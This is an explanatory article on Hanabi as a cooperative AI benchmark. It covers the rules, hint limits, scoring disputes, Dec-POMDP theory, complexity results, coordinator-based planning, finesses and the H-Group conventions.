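# Hanabi as a test of cooperation for AI agents

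## What is Hanabi and how is it played?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each player sees the other hands but never their own. The team earns a shared score by building five stacks of cards in the right order, and players may tell one another about their cards only by using a small supply of hints. Antoine Bauza designed the game, whose name is Japanese for fireworks. It came out in 2010 and won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known German prize for board games, in 2013 (Baffier, Chiu and colleagues, 2016, *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards*). The jury praised the way groups harmonise better from game to game and learn to draw the right conclusions from hints (Spiel des Jahres, *Hanabi* page).

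Playing Hanabi well depends on working out what partners know and why they act as they do, so *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark, a common test on which AI research groups can compare their methods.

### The cards and the three actions

The deck has 50 cards in red, yellow, green, blue and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build five stacks on the table, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The complete stacks use one copy of each of the 25 different cards, so the other 25 cards are spares. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five.

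On every turn a player must do exactly one of these things; nobody may pass.

- **Give a hint.** The player names one colour or one rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Pointing at only one of two green cards is against the rules. A hint spends one of the team's eight information tokens, and with no tokens left nobody can hint.
- **Discard.** The player gives up a card for good, face up, and the team gets one token back. With all eight tokens available, nobody may discard.
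- **Play a card.** The player puts a card on the table, with or without knowing what it is. If it is the next card in its colour, the stack grows. If it does not fit, the play is a misplay: the card joins the discards, no token comes back, and the team loses one of its three lives. A 5 that completes a stack returns a token, unless the team already has all eight.

After a discard or a play, the player draws a replacement without looking at its face. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and every player has taken one more turn. The score is the sum of the top cards of the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Some shuffles make that score impossible, such as a deck with all the 1s at the bottom (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022, *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*).

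Strictly, players may not communicate in any other way, but the publishers are relaxed about this. The German rulebook, Abacusspiele's *Hanabi Regel* (2021), says that nobody really manages to keep quiet and that each group will settle on how much talking to allow. The French one, Cocktail Games' *Hanabi* (2016), suggests that a group might permit remarks such as "I still know nothing about my hand". Software agents, however, can communicate only through their actions.

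### A few turns with two players

In an example game between Ana and Ben, only Ben can see Ana's hand, which is a red 2, a blue 1, a green 5, a white 3 and a yellow 4. Only Ana can see Ben's hand, which is a red 1, a green 4, a yellow 1, a blue 2 and a white 3. There are no stacks yet, and 40 cards remain in the deck.

Ana goes first. She cannot discard, because the team has all its tokens, and she knows nothing about her own cards. She sees two 1s in Ben's hand, and every stack starts with a 1. She uses a token to tell Ben that his first and third cards are 1s, so he also learns that his other three cards are not.

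Ben now has a safe play, since any 1 can be played on an empty table. But he can also see that Ana holds a blue 1 that she could play if she knew about it, and a green 5 that she might discard. He has one turn, so he can either play a card or give her a hint. He plays his first card, a red 1, which earns the team a point. He then draws a green 3 that Ana can see but he cannot.

Ana's second turn is harder, because she still has no hint about her hand. There are 44 cards she cannot see (50, less Ben's five and the red 1 on the table), and 13 of them could be played now: two red 2s, two yellow 1s, and three 1s in each of blue, green and white. A card played blind therefore has about a 30% chance of fitting. Discarding blind is safer, but it has a 5 in 44 chance (about 11%) of losing a 5, and each colour has only one. She could also spend another token to give Ben a hint.

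Suppose she discards her first card, which brings the tokens back to eight. The card is a red 2, the next card to play on the red stack. Only one other red 2 remains, and if the team loses that one too, the red stack stops at 1 and the best possible score falls to 21.

Ben still has his other 1. Of the fifteen 1s in the deck, he can see two, the red one on the table and the blue one in Ana's hand. That leaves 13 that could be his, and two of these are red and would now be misplays. If he plays the card based only on what the hint told him, he has a 2 in 13 chance of losing a life. But Ana might not have given the same hint if both his 1s had been red, and experienced players rely heavily on conventions, which are shared ways of interpreting such choices.

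A hint uses a token but leaves the deck alone, while every discard or play shortens the deck by one card. A team that discards freely to keep hinting will run out of turns to use what it has learned.

### Why hints run short

The rules put a ceiling on the number of hints in a game that reaches 25 points, and Bard and colleagues derive it for two players by counting the discards that can pay for a hint. The team plays 25 of the 50 cards, which leaves 25 spares. Not all of these can buy a usable token. When the last card leaves the deck, the two players hold ten cards between them and have one turn each. Each can use that turn to play one last useful card, so at least eight spares are stuck in their hands. That leaves 25 − 8 = 17 useful discards. The team also starts with eight tokens and earns four by completing stacks (the fifth completed stack ends the game, so its token comes too late):

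17 + 8 + 4 = 29 hints.

Those 29 hints have to cover 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank, which makes 50 facts. Bard and colleagues conclude that hints cannot give complete information about every card the team needs to play. The count alone does not quite prove this, since one hint can identify several cards. A player also does not always need both facts, as Ben's first 1 showed. But the team has to use some tokens on warnings, such as stopping a partner from discarding a 5 that will not be playable for a long time. The team also gets fewer than 29 hints if a player misplays a spare card, because discarding that card would have returned a token.

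Grooten and colleagues proved that a perfect two-player game can last at most 71 turns, correcting an earlier published figure of 65. Their longest game consists of 25 plays, 17 discards and 29 hints.

With five players, the same count gives a much lower limit. The players hold 20 cards when the deck runs out, four each. Each player can still play one, so 15 are stuck. That leaves ten useful discards and 10 + 8 + 4 = 22 hints, which is less than one hint per card. *Tips hanabi*, a strategy page on the online gaming site Board Game Arena, gives the same numbers of stuck cards for each team size. The last column below gives the upper limits on turns from Grooten and colleagues, which equal 25 plays plus the discards and hints in each row.

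| Players | Cards in hand when the deck runs out | Stuck spares | Useful discards | Most hints | Most turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 29 | 71 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 63 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 63 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 22 | 57 |

Larger teams are at a disadvantage because they end the game with more cards in hand, which they could otherwise have discarded to regain hints. Teams of three and four end with the same number only because the hand size drops from five cards to four. Larger teams are partly compensated with more information. A player in a team of five sees 16 of their partners' cards, compared with five in a team of two, and every player observes each hint, including those it does not concern.

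### Learning agents and the Hanabi Learning Environment

Many programs that play Hanabi learn by reinforcement learning. An agent chooses actions, receives observations and rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its expected total reward, which in Hanabi is the score. It learns a policy, a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, based on what it has seen so far. In self-play, all the players use the same policy or policies that trained together, so they start the game with shared habits. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs play on one team.

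Bard and colleagues released the Hanabi Learning Environment, free software for such experiments, along with their paper. On each turn the program gives the agent an observation as a string of bits, and the agent returns a number that stands for an action. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-player version, in which the observation has 658 bits. They encode the partner's cards, the stacks, the discards, the remaining tokens, lives and deck, the last action, and what hints have revealed about every card in both hands. The agent picks from at most 20 actions: five cards to play, five to discard, and five colours and five ranks to name in a hint.

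People have to remember old hints, but the software does this for the agent. It also records what each hint rules out, so after "your first card is red" the observation marks the other cards as not red. Bard and colleagues made this the default because people tend to find the memory task an uninteresting distraction, and because the game was still hard for their agents without it. Researchers who want to study memory can request a minimal observation that omits the remembered hints.

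Canaan and colleagues point out that the default contains no history before the last action. An agent in Ben's seat would still know that its third card is a 1, but several turns later it would have no record of when the hint came or what the table looked like at the time. That context matters for everything beyond the literal meaning of hints, and an agent needs its own memory to use it.

The environment takes around 0.1 milliseconds per turn, so agents can train on far more play than any person could. Bard and colleagues proposed one training budget of 100 million turns, to reward methods that learn efficiently, and another with no limit. They trained agents for 20 billion turns under the unlimited budget. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, co-author Bellemare's announcement of the release, equates this to roughly 166 million hours of human play at 30 seconds a move.

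The package also includes two smaller games for debugging. One has two colours, two cards per player, three information tokens and one life, and the other is even smaller, with a single colour. PettingZoo, another software library with a version of Hanabi, lets users set the numbers of colours, ranks, cards in hand, tokens and lives.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Researchers disagree about what a team should score when it loses its third life to a misplay. Canaan and colleagues distinguish strict scoring, which gives the team 0, from lenient scoring, which lets it keep the points it has earned.

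Abacusspiele's rules say that players get 0 points for a lost game, while Cocktail Games' rules say only that the game is lost. Bard and colleagues score a loss as 0, as does the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a 2025 benchmark. Much of the research before 2019 let players keep the points they had earned before losing, as did the Hanabi competition at a 2018 conference on computational intelligence in games.

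The choice affects how an agent ought to play. On the final turn of a game, with one life left, a blind play costs nothing under lenient scoring and puts the entire score at risk under strict scoring. It can also change which team looks better. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, scored the same two-player games both ways:

| Team | Strict mean | Lenient mean |
|---|---|---|
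| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two rule-based programs | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| A person and a program | 7.2 | 12.1 |

Under strict scoring, the mixed teams were 3.5 points behind the pairs of programs. Under lenient scoring they were 0.4 ahead, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The results changed with the scoring rule because a third misplay ended 57.4% of the mixed games but only 26.0% of the games between programs. The program-only games that ended this way all involved one deliberately reckless program. Bard and colleagues had already suggested, from experience, that the scoring rule may matter little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other, but a good deal among unfamiliar partners.

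Other departures from the standard rules also make scores hard to compare. Abacusspiele allows a hint that a partner has no blue cards, whereas the rules in Bard and colleagues' paper require a hint to match at least one card. The older human games in Fukushima and colleagues' data come from an interface that let players discard while all eight tokens were available. Grooten and colleagues trained their agents on a simplified version in which players can see their own cards, so their average of 23.7 is not evidence of skill at the real game. Human averages are also hard to interpret because, as Bard and colleagues noticed, people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, and averages over completed games exclude those attempts.

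## What kind of decision problem is Hanabi, and how does it differ from chess or poker?

All players in a game of Hanabi get the same score, so none of them has a reason to mislead the others. The game is difficult because the players act on different information, and the right action for one player depends on how the others will interpret it. Researchers model such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs.

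### The game as a Dec-POMDP

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) builds on two simpler models. In a Markov decision process, a single agent sees the full state of its world and chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state and has to estimate the rest. A Dec-POMDP has several agents, each with its own observations and actions, and a shared reward.

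*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which an agent's legal actions can vary with what it observes. Hanabi needs this because a player cannot discard while the team has all eight tokens. The components for two players are as follows.

| Component | In two-player Hanabi |
|---|---|
| Agents | The two players |
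| State | Both hands, the order of the remaining deck, the stacks, discards, tokens and lives, and whose turn it is |
| Starting distribution | Every shuffle of the 50 cards is equally likely |
| Actions | 20 for the player whose turn it is (5 plays, 5 discards, 10 hints), though some may be illegal; the other player can only wait |
| Transitions | The rules of the game, which give each action exactly one outcome once the deck order is fixed |
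| Observations | The partner's cards, everything on the table and every action, but not the player's own cards or the deck |
| Reward | One point for each card that fits; under strict scoring, the third misplay cancels all the points so far |
| Horizon | At most 89 turns |

The shuffle is the only source of chance in Hanabi. The deck order and the players' actions together determine everything else, so Fukushima and colleagues treat the shuffled deck as the single hidden variable. There are about 1.2 × 10^56 different deck orders, counting identical cards as interchangeable.

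The horizon of a two-player game is 89 turns, longer than the 71 turns of the longest perfect game. After the deal, 40 cards remain to be drawn, so the players make 40 plays or discards before the deck runs out. The eight starting tokens, plus at most one token from each of the first 39 plays or discards, allow up to 47 hints before the last draw. Each player then has one more turn, for a total of 47 + 40 + 2 = 89. A team that reached this limit would have played hardly any cards.

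An agent's action-observation history is the full list of what it has seen and done since the deal. A joint policy consists of one policy per player, each based on that player's own history. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected score.

A lone agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. Ben cannot calculate these probabilities from the rules alone. To interpret Ana's hint, he needs to know how likely she was to give it for each hand he might hold, and that depends on her policy.

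### Why a shared score does not make the game easy

Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. A set of policies, one for each player, is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own policy. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but the players do not need to have the same one in mind. *Strictly Competitive Games*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, proves that if two players take their policies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium.

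Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player the same expected payoff, v. The first player's strategy in any equilibrium secures at least v against every opponent, and the second player's strategy holds the first to at most v. Both guarantees still hold when the two strategies come from different equilibria, so the expected payoff is again v and neither player can improve on it by switching. A program that has computed any equilibrium of two-player poker is therefore guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff, on average, against every opponent, including unfamiliar ones.

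A shared reward offers no such guarantee. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose an action at the same time and both receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two agents that always pick A earn the maximum of 2, and so do two that always pick B. An agent that picks A and one that picks B get −2 together, although each is playing its part in an optimal joint policy. The payoffs don't favour A over B. In a large population split evenly between the two, random pairs average 0, which is less than the 1 any agent can guarantee by picking C.

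Both agents picking C is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. C is the safe choice with a stranger, but a team that could have agreed on A would do better with A. Choosing among equilibria is therefore part of the problem, unlike in two-player poker.

Hanabi teams can develop incompatible conventions. One team might use colour hints for cards to play immediately and rank hints for cards to keep, while another does the opposite. Either convention could work well within a team, but if a player from each team were paired together, they would soon misplay cards that their partner wanted them to save.

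*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure among language models in a much smaller game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob, without losing points, by switching a light on or leaving it off. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the right animal, loses 10 if he names the wrong one, and gains half a point if he declines to guess. Alice can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5 when he names it correctly.

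In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used the light to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Even when all the players follow the same equilibrium, it may be a bad one. Bard and colleagues give the extreme case in which nobody sends signals because nobody listens to them. One way to look for a good joint policy is to keep improving one player's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, point out that this always ends in an equilibrium, but one that can be arbitrarily far from the best. In the table above, a pair that starts at C can stay there forever, because moving to A raises their payoff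 only if both agents move.

Hanabi shares one difficulty with poker. A large bet in poker means little if a player makes it with every hand, so the value of betting on a strong hand depends on what the player does with weak ones. Bard and colleagues note that hints in Hanabi work the same way, because how a partner should respond to a hint depends on all the other situations in which the player would have given it. An agent therefore cannot judge a new way of hinting from one position alone. Unlike a poker player, who wants the opponent to misread the bet, a Hanabi player wants the partner to read the hint correctly.

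### Signals that cost something

In much of the earlier research on how agents learn to communicate, messages carried no penalty and affected the world only through what the listener did next. Game theorists call this cheap talk. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) explains that the leading methods of the time relied on it because they trained the sender by passing corrections from the receiver's neural network back through the channel, which works only if the message has no other effect.

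Hanabi has no such channel. When Ana told Ben which of his cards were 1s, she used a token and gave up a turn in which she could have played a card. Ben's hand contained five colours and four ranks, so she had only nine legal hints, all of them true statements about his cards. She could also have signalled by playing or discarding a particular card, but then she would have lost that card and drawn another from the deck.

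With free messages and an agreed code, the players could read out each other's cards. They would then have the same information, with only the deck hidden. Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 points as the best known average for such open-handed play, so not knowing the deck order lowers a good team's average by only about a tenth of a point. Most of the difficulty of the real game must come from the players' separate views. Even with free messages, the players would still have to agree on a code, as the light in the cat-and-dog game shows.

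### What the complexity results prove

Two theorems often appear in papers as evidence that Hanabi is hard, and they concern quite different things.

Baffier and colleagues studied a solitaire version of Hanabi with no hints and no hidden information. The player knows the order of the whole deck and takes the cards one at a time, choosing whether to play each card, discard it or store it for later. The problem is to determine whether the player can complete every stack, and it is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method can always find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the deck, and most experts believe that none exists.

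The result holds for decks with any number of colours and ranks, under either of these conditions:

- the player can store one card, and the deck may contain three or more copies of a card;
- the player can store two or more cards, and the deck may contain two or more copies of a card.

The problem is easy if every card is unique or if there is only one colour. With unique cards, the player should keep each card until it fits and then play it immediately, so the only question is whether the hand is large enough.

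The paper also gives a general algorithm. Its running time grows as N(h² + hc) · c^h · n^(h+c−1) for N cards, c colours, n ranks and h stored cards, so it increases exponentially with the number of colours or stored cards. For the ordinary deck with four stored cards (equivalent to a five-card hand under the normal rules), the formula gives about 440 billion steps, ignoring constant factors, which is a lot but feasible for a computer.

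The second theorem is about agents that have separate information. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied the problem of deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a given reward. They proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could always guess correctly which path to follow. For a single agent under the same condition, the problem is PSPACE-complete with partial observation. With full observation it is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time.

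NEXP is provably larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so no fast general method for Dec-POMDPs can exist. Researchers strongly believe the same is true of NP-complete problems but have not proved it. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in ordinary exponential time, as most experts think, the worst cases of Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time.

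The proof uses a tiling puzzle on an enormous grid, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The process picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent must name a tile for its own square without knowing which square the other has. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid, so finding a perfect joint policy is as hard as solving the puzzle. Hanabi players face a similar problem when they choose conventions, because how they interpret one hint has to fit with how they interpret all the others.

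Neither theorem shows how hard the 50-card game is. Both describe how the required computation grows across an infinite family of problems, and Hanabi with its usual deck is a single member. Baffier and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive search solves any game with a fixed deck in technically constant time, however long that may be. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem covers Dec-POMDPs as a class and does not show that larger versions of Hanabi are among the hard ones.

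Worst-case results do not prevent good play. Sokota and colleagues report that even guaranteeing a nearly optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete in general, yet a hand-written program in Bard and colleagues' tests averaged 24.89 points with five players. The theorems do rule out a fast, exact method that works for every Dec-POMDP. But even such a method might be little help in Hanabi, because complexity theorists measure running time against the size of the problem's description, and a full table of Hanabi's states would have more than 10^56 rows.

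### A coordinator who sees only public information

Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, rejected central planning for Hanabi because the players are not allowed to share their private information. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, found a way to plan centrally without pooling that information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the players know. In Hanabi this includes the stacks, the discards, the tokens and every past action, but nobody's hand. Before each turn, the coordinator gives the acting player a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each private observation the player might have. If Ana is playing with Ben, her prescription lists an action for every hand he could be holding. She looks at his actual hand and takes the matching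 action.

The players do not need a real coordinator. Sokota and colleagues suggest thinking of each player as carrying an identical copy of the coordinator. All the copies receive the same public information, so they issue the same prescriptions.

Nayyar and colleagues use a small example to show how a coordinator's viewpoint reduces the number of strategy pairs to compare. Two controllers both see a shared bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses one of two actions. Each controller's strategy must specify an action for four combinations of bits, so each has 2^4 = 16 possible strategies, and together they have 256 pairs. A coordinator can treat each value of the shared bit separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which are rules for choosing an action based on the private bit. That gives 16 pairs per value, or 32 in total.

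In a longer game, the coordinator also keeps a public belief: the probabilities over hidden cards that follow from common knowledge. Because everyone knows the prescription, everyone can update the belief after an action by Bayes' rule. If γ is the prescription and *a* is the action that Ana takes, then for each hand *h* that Ben might hold,

P(*h* | *a*) ∝ P(*h*) if γ(*h*) = *a*, and 0 otherwise.

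The update removes every hand for which Ana would have done something else and rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose her prescription on the first turn is to point out Ben's 1s if he has any, and otherwise to name the colour of his first card. Before she acts, the public probability that he has no 1s is about 15%. If she names a colour, it rises to 100%, even though she mentioned only colour.

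This turns the team's problem into a single-agent POMDP in which the hidden state is the full state of the game and the actions are the prescriptions. The coordinator is the only decision-maker, so it does not have to guess another agent's policy. Nayyar and colleagues proved that every joint policy has a matching coordinator strategy with the same expected result, and vice versa, so the best coordinator does exactly as well as the best team. The coordinator can find its strategy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the game. Ana and Ben can both compute the same public belief, so Ana does not have to reason endlessly about what Ben believes about what she believes.

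Sokota and colleagues tested the benefit on six games small enough to solve exactly. A simple learning method solved all six when applied to the coordinator's problem. Five methods that trained the agents in the usual way did worse, even after tuning. Three of them solved four games each, one solved three, and one solved only one.

The approach assumes that the players agree on the coordinator in advance. If Ana and a stranger use different coordinators, they will draw different conclusions from the same action, and they will again face the problem of choosing an equilibrium.

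For Hanabi, the coordinator's problem is also far too large to solve directly. There are 25 kinds of card, so a partner's five cards could form up to 25^5, or about 9.8 million, hands. About 9 million of these are possible given how many copies of each card the deck contains. A prescription assigns one of 20 actions to each possible hand, so there are around 20^9,000,000 prescriptions for a single turn, a number with more than 11 million digits. Illegal actions and earlier hints reduce this number, but it is still far too large for most of the game.

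By contrast, a player who looks at the partner's actual hand and treats the partner's policy as fixed compares only about 20 options. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a search of this kind that takes four seconds per move. It is fast because it keeps the existing conventions, while the coordinator considers every possible convention at once.

Sokota and colleagues' algorithm for the coordinator's problem handles games with tens of thousands of states, compared with the hundreds typical of earlier work, but it does not scale to Hanabi. The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster and colleagues built on the same idea, handles two-player Hanabi by approximating both the public belief and the choice of prescription.

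## How can an action say more than its literal content?

A hint names a colour or a rank, and its literal content is what a player can deduce from it and the cards they can see. Players who relied on literal content alone would often run out of hint tokens before identifying enough cards. Players do better if they also ask why a partner chose one action over another, or if they agree on a code in which hints stand for numbers.

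### What a hint establishes on its own

Fukushima and colleagues give an example of the literal calculation. Suppose hints that pointed to other cards have shown Ben that one of his cards is not yellow, green or white, and not a 1. It must be a red or blue card from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card fits only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Ben counts the copies he cannot see:

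| Card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Fits now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies fit, so the card has a 5/8 chance of failing.

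Counting one card at a time works here because Ben has no information about the rest of his hand. If he knew another of his cards was the red 5, he would exclude that copy, and the chance of failing would be 4/7. In general, he has to consider every hand the hints allow. If m copies of a card are unseen and a hand uses n of them, that card contributes a factor of m(m − 1)…(m − n + 1), and the product of these factors is the hand's weight. The literal failure probability is the share of the total weight from hands in which the card he plays does not fit.

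### Inferring a partner's reasons

Now suppose Ana names blue and points to this card alone. Taken literally, the hint narrows the card to a blue 2, 4 or 5. Two of the four unseen copies fit, so the chance of failing is 1/2. But Ana can see the card, and she is unlikely to use a token and a turn to point out a useless one. If she would certainly give this hint when the card fits, but only one time in ten when it does not, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of failing to 0.2/2.2, or about 9%.

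Bard and colleagues observe that beginners reason this way in their first game, pointing out playable cards and confidently playing cards they have only partly identified.

The choice between two possible hints can also be informative. In Bard and colleagues' four-player example, Ana can give a hint to Ben, who plays next. The red stack is empty and the yellow stack has reached 2, so Ben's red 1 is playable and his yellow 1 is useless. Ana could name the 1s, which would point to both cards, but she can instead name red, which points only to the playable one.

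Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is red. Only three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so the hint alone gives him little reason to play the card. But Ben can see that Cara has a blue 1 that Ana could have pointed out instead, so he concludes that his red card must be at least as useful. He may also suspect that he has another 1 that can't be played, which would explain why Ana named the colour and not the rank.

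### The finesse

Ana has an even better move in the same position, which players call a finesse. It takes three steps.

1. Ana tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which does not fit yet. Cara cannot see it, and the only 2 that the team could play now is the white one. She assumes that Ana wants her to play a white 2.
2. Ben moves before Cara, and he can see that her card is red. If nothing changes, Cara will misplay it. Ana can see this too, so her hint looks like a blunder unless the red 1 will be on the table by Cara's turn. Only Ben can put it there. He concludes that he has the red 1, even though nobody has given him a hint about it, and plays the card in an agreed position, usually the one he drew most recently.
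3. The red stack now stands at 1. Cara plays her 2, and it fits.

The team has played two cards for one token. The hint's literal content did not concern Ben's hand at all.

Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, define this kind of move mathematically. They start from a policy that all the players expect one another to follow. A self-explaining deviation is a pair of actions by two players that meets these conditions:

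- given what the first player can see, the pair of actions leads to at least as high an expected score as the usual policy;
- the first action has little or no probability under the usual policy, so the second player notices it;
- the second player can work out the reply from public information and the first action alone.

A small game illustrates this. Alice stands on a balcony, and Bob stands below beside a lever that either opens a trampoline or releases a tiger. Only Alice can see which. Jumping makes sense only if there is a trampoline, so if Alice jumps, Bob should pull the lever. But if she never jumps and he never pulls, both are safe, and neither can do better by changing alone. Alice would die if she jumped and Bob did nothing, and Bob has no reason to pull if she never jumps. Improving one player's policy at a time would therefore never find the solution in which she jumps and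 he pulls.

In Hu and colleagues' planning algorithm, IMPROVISED, both players use public information to calculate which pair of unexpected actions would raise the expected score most. The first player then looks at the cards that only she can see and takes her action from the pair if it beats her usual one. The second player recognises that the usual policy would never take this action and gives the planned reply. IMPROVISED was the first method to produce finesses in Hanabi. It can fail when two replies look equally good, because the second player cannot tell which one the first player intended.

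### Conventions that people write down

Even players who all understand a finesse in principle must agree on which card Ben should play. Regular teams settle such details in advance. The best-known set of rules belongs to the H-Group, an online community that began in February 2016. According to its *About* page, the group agrees on its conventions at the start of each game and publishes them for anyone to use.

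The H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* takes about an hour to read and introduces eight basic ideas. The H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* spells out how they fit together. The most important are these:

- A player's oldest card that no hint has pointed to is the "chop", the next card to discard.
- Each hint is mainly about one card, even if it points to several. If it points to the chop, it is about the chop. Otherwise it is about the leftmost card that had no hint before.
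- A hint is either an instruction to play a card or a warning to keep it. Warnings apply only to the chop, and only if it is a 5, a 2 whose other copy is not in sight, or the last copy of a card the team still needs.
- Players should point only to cards that the team will eventually play.

The last rule would have helped Ben in the opening example, where his second 1 had a 2 in 13 chance of being a misplay based on the hint's literal content alone. Under the H-Group's rules, Ana would not have pointed to two red 1s, because the team can use only one, so Ben could have played the second card safely.

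The H-Group's *The Finesse* specifies what Ben should do when a hint to Cara implies that he has a missing card. He first looks among his hinted cards for one that could be the missing card. If there is none, he plays his leftmost unhinted card. He should usually play at once, even if he has other useful things to do, because until he does, Cara believes something false about her own hand.

A more advanced move, the bluff, exploits this obligation. Ana's hint makes Ben think he has the card that connects to Cara's, but he plays a different card that also fits. The H-Group allows this only when Ben is next to move, and restricts which cards Ana may point to, so that Cara can tell afterwards that it was a bluff.

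H-Group players also assign meanings to plays and discards. A player who discards their chop when they know they could play a card is signalling an emergency, such as a partner being about to lose an important card. Near the end of the game, discarding the second card for no obvious reason can mean that a partner's second card is playable.

In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) describes learning the convention system, which has levels numbered from 1 to 25. Before that, Chen's friends had a few informal habits, including a kind of finesse, and rarely if ever got a perfect score. Chen found that a team that makes few mistakes can get a perfect score more often than not using only the level 2 conventions.

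Experts still miss the perfect score of 25 in some games. A player commenting on Chen's post reported about 200 games with the most advanced conventions, in which the strongest players scored 25 in 80–83% of games. One three-player team barely reached 90%. These records do not separate the effect of the conventions from that of practice, and the players were getting better at both. Chen adds that strong players break the rules when a position requires it, and sometimes avoid an efficient hint because a partner might misread it.

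Written rules also let programs adopt people's habits. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* includes the level 1 H-Group conventions in the instructions for some of its agents, to help them play like the human proxies they are paired with.

### When an expected hint does not come

If players always warn each other about important cards, the lack of a warning is informative too. Bard and colleagues point out that a convention specifies when to send a signal, so not sending it shows that the player is not in one of those situations.

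In the opening example, Ana's blind discard had an 11% chance of losing a 5. Suppose she and Ben had agreed that her first card was next in line for discarding and that he would always warn her if it was a 5. When he played his red 1 instead of giving a hint, Ana would have learned that her first card was not a 5, and neither player would have used a token. The card was a red 2, so she would still have lost something useful. This is one reason to allow warnings about 2s as well, as the H-Group does.

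Many players consider it common sense that the oldest unhinted card is safe to discard, and Board Game Arena lists this assumption among its players' conventions. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) calls it almost self-evident, because a card that nobody gives hints about is probably worthless. The inference is less reliable when the partner has never agreed to give warnings or had no hint token left, since they may have stayed silent for those reasons instead.

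### Hints as numbers

Instead of reasoning about a partner's intentions, a team can agree on a code. Cox and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, adapted one from puzzles in which people have to work out the colours of their own hats. Their recommendation strategy is for five players with four cards each. Every hand gets a number for the best action its holder could take:

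| Number | Action | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play the first card | 4 | Discard the first card |
| 1 | Play the second card | 5 | Discard the second card |
| 2 | Play the third card | 6 | Discard the third card |
| 3 | Play the fourth card | 7 | Discard the fourth card |

A fixed list of priorities determines the number, so everyone who can see a hand gives it the same number. A playable 5 comes first, then the playable card with the lowest rank, then a useless card to discard.

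Suppose Ana's four partners, in turn order, have the numbers 2, 5, 0 and 7. She adds them to get 14 and takes the remainder after dividing by 8, which is 6. To announce a number from 0 to 3, she names a rank in the hand of her first, second, third or fourth partner. For 4 to 7, she names a colour in one of those hands, in the same order. So she announces 6 by naming any colour in her third partner's hand. Every hand contains at least one colour and one rank, so all eight messages are always available.

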